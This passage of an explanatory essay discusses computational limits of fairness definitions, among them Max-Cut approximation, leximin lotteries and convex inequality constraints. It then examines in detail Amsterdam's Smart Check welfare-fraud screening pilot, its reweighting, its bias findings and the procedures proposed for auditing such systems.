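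With 30 parties, the designer also needs to know what each of about a billion possible coalitions could earn, and nobody has that data. Large groups of people rarely negotiate this way. Hamilton and colleagues observe that as societies grow, they reorganise into layers and specialised parts, and suggest that this helps them cope with computing demands. Thirty villages might send five regional delegates, who can form only 31 coalitions. But a village that would do better with partners in another region then has nobody to argue for that partnership.

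### Accepting an approximate answer

When the best solution would take too long to find, a program may still guarantee a good one. Suppose a teacher is seating pupils at two tables and wants to separate as many quarrelling pairs as possible. This is Max-Cut, another NP-hard problem. Tossing a coin for each pupil separates half of the pairs on average. A method by Goemans and Williamson guarantees an average of at least 87.8% of the best possible number. It first solves an easier problem, called a semidefinite relaxation, which represents pupils as points on a sphere. It then cuts the sphere in two at random.

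Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse* that OpenAI's October 2026 proof of the Unique Games Conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than such relaxations is NP-hard. For Max-Cut, this means no fast algorithm can guarantee more than about 87.8% of the best result unless P equals NP.

A guarantee about the total does not determine who bears the shortfall. Salem, Tate and Eidenbenz (2024), in *Expected Maximin Fairness in Max-Cut and other Combinatorial Optimization Problems*, divide the pairs into groups and ask how the worst-off group does. In some cases, the Goemans–Williamson method never separates any of one group's pairs, although other seatings would. So the method with the best guarantee for the total can be much less fair than tossing coins.

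### Drawing lots

Suppose there are three pupils and they all quarrel with one another. However the teacher seats them, at least one pair shares a table. If each pair counts as a group, the worst-off group gets 0 in every seating, so maximising the smallest benefit gives the teacher no reason to prefer one seating to another. But if the teacher draws lots for which pupil sits alone, each pair is separated two times in three. No lottery can do better for the worst-off pair, because no seating separates more than two of the three pairs.

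Salem and colleagues show how to find the best lottery exactly. Their linear program has one variable for the probability of each seating, and it maximises a number z subject to every group's average benefit being at least z. Linear programs are normally easy to solve, but 30 pupils can sit at two tables in more than 500 million ways, so this one has too many variables.

Hartman and colleagues can avoid listing every outcome if a program can quickly maximise a weighted total of people's benefits. Suppose a city can run one extra bus, either past Hana's home, saving her 10 hours, or past Ivan's, saving him 6. With weights of 3/8 for Hana and 5/8 for Ivan, the weighted total is 3.75 whichever route the city picks. No lottery can give both of them more than 3.75 hours on average, because that would raise the weighted total above 3.75. A lottery with a 3/8 chance for Hana and a 5/8 chance for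 Ivan gives each of them exactly 3.75 hours on average, so it must be the best. The right weights prove that the lottery is fair, and checking them only requires maximising a weighted total.

Hartman and colleagues extend this idea from max-min to leximin. Their algorithm has one round for each person. Round t makes the sum of the t smallest average benefits as large as possible without reducing the sums reached in earlier rounds. It carries out each round by repeatedly maximising a weighted total of people's benefits. If it gets within, say, 10% of the best weighted total, the lottery is within 10% of leximin by their definition. For items that can't be divided and have additive values, it finds an exact leximin lottery quickly, although finding the best single allocation is NP-hard.

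A lottery that is fair on average no longer guarantees a fair result. For the two people with items worth 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4, tossing a coin for the whole lot gives each an average of 15. This is a perfect leximin lottery and takes no computing, but one person ends up with 30 and the other with nothing. Many people would prefer the shortcut's 17 and 13. Lotteries suit decisions that recur, such as a new seating plan each week, because luck then tends to even out. A hospital with one bed can defend a lottery only by arguing that equal chances are fair in themselves.

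### Convex constraints and exact solvers

Another way to avoid the search is to choose a requirement that keeps the problem convex. In a convex problem, any mixture of two acceptable solutions is acceptable, and a solution that no small change can improve is the best overall. Sundar and colleagues designed their limit on inequality with this in mind. For n shares it is

(1 − ε + ε√n) × √(sum of the squared shares) ≤ sum of the shares,

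where ε runs from 0, which requires nothing, to 1, which requires equal shares. Adding it to a convex problem leaves the problem convex, so the same kind of solver still works. They tested it on a damaged electricity network, where an operator has to decide whose supply to cut and by how much.

The approach suits electricity, water or money, which can be divided. It doesn't work for the sisters, because a point halfway between giving Dora the piano and giving it to Ella would leave each with half a piano. The formula also controls only how spread out the shares are, so it can't account for a claim such as a hospital's need for power.

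For moderate problems with whole items, the best choice is often an exact solver, which covers every possibility but rules out most of them in groups. Suppose a program already has the split of 17 and 13. If it then tries giving one person the items worth 8, 6 and 5, the other can get at most 11, so it can reject all four ways of placing the remaining two items without checking each one. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026) applies solvers of this kind to fairness across combinations of groups. Their running time can't be predicted with certainty, and even a small case can take hours, as the search for a counterexample to EFX did. But a solver that has to stop early can usually report both the best solution so far and a limit on how much better any other could be, which a simple shortcut can't do.

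### Hard to compute and hard to define

A goal can be clear but hard to compute. Two heirs who want the most equal split of 40 items know exactly what they want, and a faster computer would help them find it. The hospital can already work out quickly what maximin recommends for three patients, but it still has to decide whether that is a good reason to give Boris the bed, and a faster computer wouldn't help with that decision.

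A standard can also be precise and easy to meet but fail to serve its purpose. For example, giving every defendant the same score can meet Kleinberg and colleagues' conditions, but a judge would learn nothing from the scores. Salem and colleagues mention a program that selects nobody, which treats all groups equally, just as leaving the hospital bed empty would.

Subgroup fairness involves both difficult choices and difficult computation, and the two are easy to confuse. Checking for bias against one named group, such as disabled women, is quick. An agency only needs to decide that the group matters and collect the data. If it says it can't check because there are too many subgroups, it is presenting a choice as a limit of computing.

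### Choosing a definition because it is easy to solve

Some researchers cite ease of use as a reason to prefer a definition. Kearns and colleagues say a main attraction of comparing statistics across a few groups is that people can achieve and check equality without making assumptions about the population. Sundar and colleagues promote their limit partly because adding it makes a problem no harder to solve. *Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness* (2025) replaces its measure with one that needs only a single auxiliary model, however many subgroups there are.

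Other researchers choose objectives despite their computational difficulty. Kearns and colleagues proposed a stricter definition knowing that it was hard to check, then looked for methods that worked in practice. Hartman and colleagues note that researchers often choose leximin even though it is usually harder to compute than the total. Ease of solution is therefore only one influence on the choice of objective. These examples come from research papers, though, and a bank or hospital with a deadline may well give ease of solution more weight.

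There is a good argument for choosing a standard that is simple enough to compute. Hamilton and colleagues point out that if nobody can compute the best outcome for society, its merits are irrelevant in practice. A simple standard is also easier for outsiders to check, which helps people who want to challenge a decision. The risk is that a team replaces the standard it wanted with one it can compute, and after a year forgets that the two were different.

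A team can guard against this by writing down the original standard and solving some small cases exactly. With the five items, the shortcut left the worse-off person with 13 when 15 was possible, a loss of 13%. If losses like that are common, the people affected may prefer to let a solver run overnight. Small cases can expose a bad shortcut with little computation, though they can't prove that a shortcut works well on large ones.

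## Checking the result in use: Amsterdam's welfare screening system

In 2019, Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a program to pick out welfare applications that deserved investigation. The city checked it more carefully than most would before trying it on real people, but it still went wrong in use. Amsterdam had good reason to be careful because an algorithm had contributed to a national scandal in which the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefits fraud. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

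The attempt is unusually well documented. When reporters asked for the code in 2023, the city shared it immediately. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains that privacy law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so the reporters wrote tests and officials ran them on the real data. Rotterdam, by contrast, told the same organisation that it had never run code to test whether its own model flagged vulnerable groups too often.

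Ordinarily, a caseworker reads each application and passes suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon the applicant or visit the person's home unannounced. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), investigators find no wrongdoing in more than half of these investigations. Smart Check was meant to take over the caseworker's initial review. The city wanted fewer investigations, a larger share of them justified, and no bias against vulnerable groups.

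### A label made from past investigations

The program gave each application a risk score based on 15 characteristics, such as the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can reveal ethnicity indirectly. They chose a type of model that lets staff see which characteristics raised a score.

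Amsterdam's screening system learned from about 3,400 past investigations, using the label "investigation-worthy", which the city admitted staff applied subjectively. The label also covers outcomes as different as a rejection, a smaller benefit and a request to correct the paperwork. A program trained on it can't tell a cheat from someone who filled in a form badly, and it copies any bias in past investigators' judgements.

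The training data also included only people the city had already chosen to investigate. More than 50% of them carried the label, whereas caseworkers flagged about 7% of people in the ordinary process. The program therefore learned from a population in which problems were far more common than in the one the city used it on.

### Four measures of the first model

The first model's results for applicants with and without Dutch nationality depend on which measure one reads.

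| Measure | Non-Dutch | Dutch | Worse for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 53.04% | 34.58% | Non-Dutch |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 17.68% | 13.70% | Non-Dutch |
| False positive rate | 43.88% | 25.86% | Non-Dutch |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 33.33% | 39.60% | Dutch |

Dutch applicants fare worse in the last row because a flag on one of them was more likely to be a mistake, even though a non-Dutch applicant with nothing wrong was much more likely to be flagged than a Dutch one. Both can be true because the base rates differ. The figures imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in these data and 47% of the Dutch ones deserved investigation. Those shares are far above any in the ordinary process, so the table is a better guide to how the measures relate than to how many people the program would flag in practice.

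The city decided to equalise, across groups, the share of each whole group that the program wrongly flagged. *The Fairness Handbook* (City of Amsterdam, 2022), its guide for developers, tells them to work out which groups a system might harm, and how, before choosing a measure. Here the main harm was an investigation without cause, and the city wanted to spread that burden evenly. It rejected another measure, the share of flags that were wrong, as too concerned with efficiency. The objection was sound, because a program could flag 500 of every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants and 10 of every 1,000 Dutch ones, be wrong 40% of the time in both groups, and still count as fair by that measure. Investigators would then pursue 200 blameless people in the first group and four in the second.

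The city's measure is also easier to calculate. An office needs only the applications it investigates, while a false positive rate also requires knowing how many of the applicants it did not investigate had done nothing wrong.

But two groups can score the same on this measure even when blameless applicants in one group are flagged more often. Suppose the city had lowered the non-Dutch figure to 13.70%, the same as the Dutch one, so that 137 of every 1,000 applicants in each group were wrongly flagged. Only about 403 of every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants had nothing worth investigating, compared with 530 of every 1,000 Dutch applicants. The program would therefore have wrongly flagged 34% of blameless non-Dutch applicants and 26% of blameless Dutch ones. Someone who thinks that only a faulty application can justify an investigation would still call that unfair.

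### Reweighting the training data

The first model was also nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The team knew the project would end if they couldn't correct the bias, so they tried reweighting.

Training adjusts a program until its total error over past cases is as small as possible. Reweighting changes how much each case counts towards that total. The usual weight is

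(share of cases in the person's group × share of cases with that label) / share of cases with both.

Suppose 600 of 1,000 past cases involve people with a Western nationality and the other 400 involve people with a non-Western nationality. In the first group, 260 are labelled investigation-worthy, and in the second, 240 are.

| | Investigation-worthy | Not worthy |
|---|---|---|
| Western | 260 cases, weight 1.15 | 340 cases, weight 0.88 |
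| Non-Western | 240 cases, weight 0.83 | 160 cases, weight 1.25 |

With these weights, exactly half of each group counts as worthy, so nationality no longer helps predict the label. Amsterdam moved its weights in the same directions. Reweighting the data made fairness part of the objective without adding a term or a constraint. The method set the trade-off between fairness and accuracy, so nobody had to defend it to the city's politicians.

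The method is meant to remove the whole difference between the groups' labels. This corrects the labels if past investigators caused the difference, but if some of it was real, the program learns to miss problems in one group and flag too many in the other.

In testing, reweighting worked as the team intended. Western and non-Western applicants were now wrongly flagged at almost the same rate, and in the city's own tests the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But among flagged applicants, the gap between the two groups in the share flagged wrongly grew substantially. The gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and people without children also grew substantially, and the city had not looked at parents at all.

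### The pilot

For about three months in 2023 (accounts of the exact dates differ), Smart Check scored nearly 1,600 real applications, and this time a flag could lead to an investigation.

The program flagged more people than caseworkers had, although it was meant to flag fewer, and its flags were barely more likely to lead to something worth investigating. It was also biased again, mostly in the opposite direction. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones. In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot. The city estimates that the project cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

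Several things could have gone wrong, and they call for different repairs.

The threshold was probably too low. Smart Check flagged scores above 0.56. Suppose such a score meant a 56% chance of a problem in the training data, where about half the cases were worthy. If only 7% of ordinary applications are worthy, the odds become

(0.56/0.44) × (0.07/0.93) = 0.096,

which is a chance of about 9%. A threshold of about 0.94 would have been needed to restore the original meaning. This is a rough calculation, because it takes the share that caseworkers flagged as the true share and assumes that faulty applications look alike in both populations. Lighthouse Reports also suspects the threshold and considers it easy to fix. The city could even have tried higher thresholds on paper, since anyone who scores above 0.9 also scores above 0.56, and staff had already checked those people.

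A higher threshold might not have removed the bias, though. Another possibility is that the applicants had changed. The team tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and used it more than a year later. If more Dutch applicants in 2023 had several recent addresses, for example, their scores would have risen even though the model was the same. Comparing the 15 characteristics in the two periods would show whether anything like this happened.

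Chance may also have played a part. Suppose the program wrongly flagged 10% of 800 men and 12.2% of 800 women, making women 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged. A fair program would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. If the shares were 20% and 24.4%, it would do so only about one time in 30. A figure like "22% more likely" is therefore hard to interpret without the counts behind it. The city would have needed about 6,400 applications to detect the smaller gap reliably.

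Finally, the problem may lie partly in how wrong flags are counted. A flag counts as wrong when staff find nothing worth investigating. If staff were quicker to find fault with non-Dutch applicants, fewer flags on them would count as wrong, and the program would seem biased against the Dutch. This is conjecture, but the city had reason to examine it. Research in 2023 found discrimination and racism within the city's organisation, according to Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, a letter from the city government to the council. An outside committee was looking into an anonymous complaint about the welfare department.

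### Whether less bias on one measure means more on another

Based on the reweighting, Lighthouse Reports argues that when groups differ in how often they deserve investigation, reducing bias under one definition is mathematically guaranteed to increase it under another.

The conflict theorem only rules out closing all the gaps at once. It doesn't rule out narrowing all of them, and Smart Check's first model had room to do so. Suppose better information had let the model avoid some of its mistakes. Per 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, it would still have made 354 correct flags, but 130 wrong ones instead of 177. Per 1,000 Dutch applicants, it would have made 235 correct flags instead of 209, and 110 wrong ones instead of 137.

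| Gap between the groups, in percentage points | First model | With better information |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18.5 | 13.9 |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| False positive rate | 18.0 | 11.5 |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 6.3 | 5.0 |

Every gap is smaller, and fewer blameless people in either group face an investigation.

Lighthouse's description fits what happened in Amsterdam, because reweighting adds no information. It mostly moves people in one group down the ranking and people in the other up. If the program stops flagging the lowest-scoring of the non-Dutch applicants it had flagged, those it still flags are more likely to have real problems. Their share of wrong flags, already below the Dutch share, then falls further below it. A team that only adjusts weights or thresholds should expect this kind of trade-off, though finding better data or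 fixing the label may avoid it, at least for a while.

### The people who wanted it stopped

Before the pilot, the city consulted its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and Deloitte, and all of them approved. The Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients, advocates and others who represent the people the program would score, did not approve. Officials first presented the plan to the council in autumn 2021. Its objections led the city to use fewer characteristics and to drop age, but in March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and "should be discontinued". It argued that scoring everyone was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

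openresearch.amsterdam's *Citizen panel*, a page on how the city involves residents, credits the council with "valuable input" and leaves out its call to stop. The omission matters because the two sides were answering different questions. The city had asked how to build the program well, and the council replied that it should not build it. Consultation of this kind can improve a list of characteristics, but it has no place for that reply.

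Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the council would ever have agreed, because its members were too emotional about the benefits system. He may be right, but benefit recipients elsewhere are wary too. Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025) describes surveys of more than 3,200 people in the United States and Britain, who chose between a slow decision by a person and a faster one by AI with more wrongful rejections. Benefit recipients were less willing than others to accept the AI. Other people overestimated how much recipients would trust it, even when the researchers paid them for accurate guesses. The surveys concerned decisions on benefits, not the choice of whom to investigate, but they give officials good reason not to guess what recipients think.

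A committee of recipients has no obvious right to a veto, since the taxpayers who fund welfare also have a stake in it. Elected representatives could have weighed the interests of both groups. But city council members learned of the project only in March 2023, the month officials planned to start the pilot, and nobody asked them to vote on it.

De Koning and others on the team wanted about 12 more months to test and refine Smart Check rather than scrap it because of the pilot's results. Their request had some merit, because at the pilot's pace a year would have brought in roughly 5,000 to 6,000 more applications, enough to distinguish a modest bias from chance. But every month of testing would have exposed real applicants to a program that the team could not say was free of discrimination. The team could have examined the threshold and the changed population without new investigations, so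 pausing to do that first seems better.

Others objected that ending the pilot left a biased process in place. The city had also tested its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, points out that going back to the caseworkers was also a decision, and that their process has biases of its own. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asks why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council agreed that the old process discriminated, and added that the council had always said so.

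The caseworkers' bias is a strong reason to repair the old process, but less of a reason to adopt Smart Check, which in the pilot had similar biases, flagged more people and found problems no more reliably. If the program had halved the number of needless investigations, the choice would have been much harder.

Some critics would have rejected the system whatever its results. Amnesty International argues that risk profiling in fields such as social security has systematically led to human rights violations. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, thought the flaws could not be fixed, because nobody can predict how a particular citizen will behave. He suggested building an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but don't apply. Such a program could use similar data and make as many errors, but a person flagged by mistake would get an unnecessary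 letter instead of being investigated.

### A routine for checking

An office that still wants to try such a program should begin by testing its existing process. Complaints are not an adequate test, because an applicant who is unfairly investigated can't see how the office treated everyone else. Gemeente Amsterdam counted 301 complaints in three years about how staff had treated people, while only four complaints since 2020 had the word "discrimination" in their description. In its letter, the city proposes the better method of adding some randomly chosen checks to those that staff make on suspicion. Random checks also reveal what the usual process misses. But most of them will trouble people who have done nothing wrong, so they should be as light as possible.

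The old process and the new program then need the same tests, on several measures and on groups beyond those the team is worried about. Amsterdam corrected for nationality but missed parents. De Zwart had warned before the pilot that reweighting might leave women with a migration background worse off even if migrants as a whole did better. A pilot of this size is too small to check every combination. Dividing 1,600 people by sex, nationality and parenthood gives eight groups of about 200. If the program wrongly flags 10% of people, each group should have about 20 wrong flags, but chance alone could easily make it 12 or 28. It makes more sense to name two or three combinations in advance, with advice from people like the Participation Council's members, and collect enough cases to test those.

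Before acting on any score, the office can run the program alongside its caseworkers for a few months and compare their biases. Accounts of Amsterdam's pilot disagree about whether a person reviewed the same applications in parallel. Pulitzer Center reports that someone did, while Lighthouse Reports writes that the program fully replaced the old process, which made such a comparison impossible. A trial run can also show early on, without any investigations, whether the program flags too many people. An office that expects to flag fewer than 7% of applicants can count the flags at the end of the first week.

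Monitoring has to continue afterwards and cover the staff as well as the program. Under the procedure in the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the city's public entry for Smart Check, one employee decides whether a flagged application deserves investigation, another investigates it, and a third makes the final decision. Even if the program flags groups equally, staff can treat them unequally at any of these stages. For this reason, *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an independent audit of a public employment system, follows five years of real decisions through the whole recruitment process. It notes that little such evidence exists. The office should also keep its data and every version of the model. When Amsterdam reran parts of its analysis for the reporters, it could not reproduce its division of the data into training and test cases.

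The plan should include rules for stopping the pilot before any results arrive. Amsterdam had said it would judge the pilot on bias and accuracy, yet officials still disagreed afterwards about whether the results were bad enough to end it. One simple rule could be to stop if more than 120 of the first 200 flags are wrong. A program whose flags are wrong half the time, about as good as the city's investigations had been, would be stopped by bad luck in about one in 500 pilots. One whose flags are wrong 65% of the time would be stopped in about 92% of pilots. The office also needs a similar limit for the gap between groups and a minimum number of cases before that limit applies.

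The public record should include the outcome, whatever it is. The register lists Smart Check as out of use, but the entry still contains the claims that the program treats most groups more equally than the old process and assesses applications better than staff do. Gemeente.nu's *Algoritmekader vaak papieren werkelijkheid, ingekochte algoritmes blinde vlek* (2026) reports that other registrations are incomplete too, and that many officials do not know the national guidelines on algorithms or find them too complex.

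Someone must also have the duty to act on a bad result. *Minister seeks inquiry into benefit fines for non-Dutch surnames* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that an internal analysis at the Dutch benefits agency UWV found that its fraud unit fined people with non-Dutch surnames more often and more harshly. The agency's board had held the analysis since December 2025. The minister called for a thorough investigation in October 2026, after journalists had made the analysis public.
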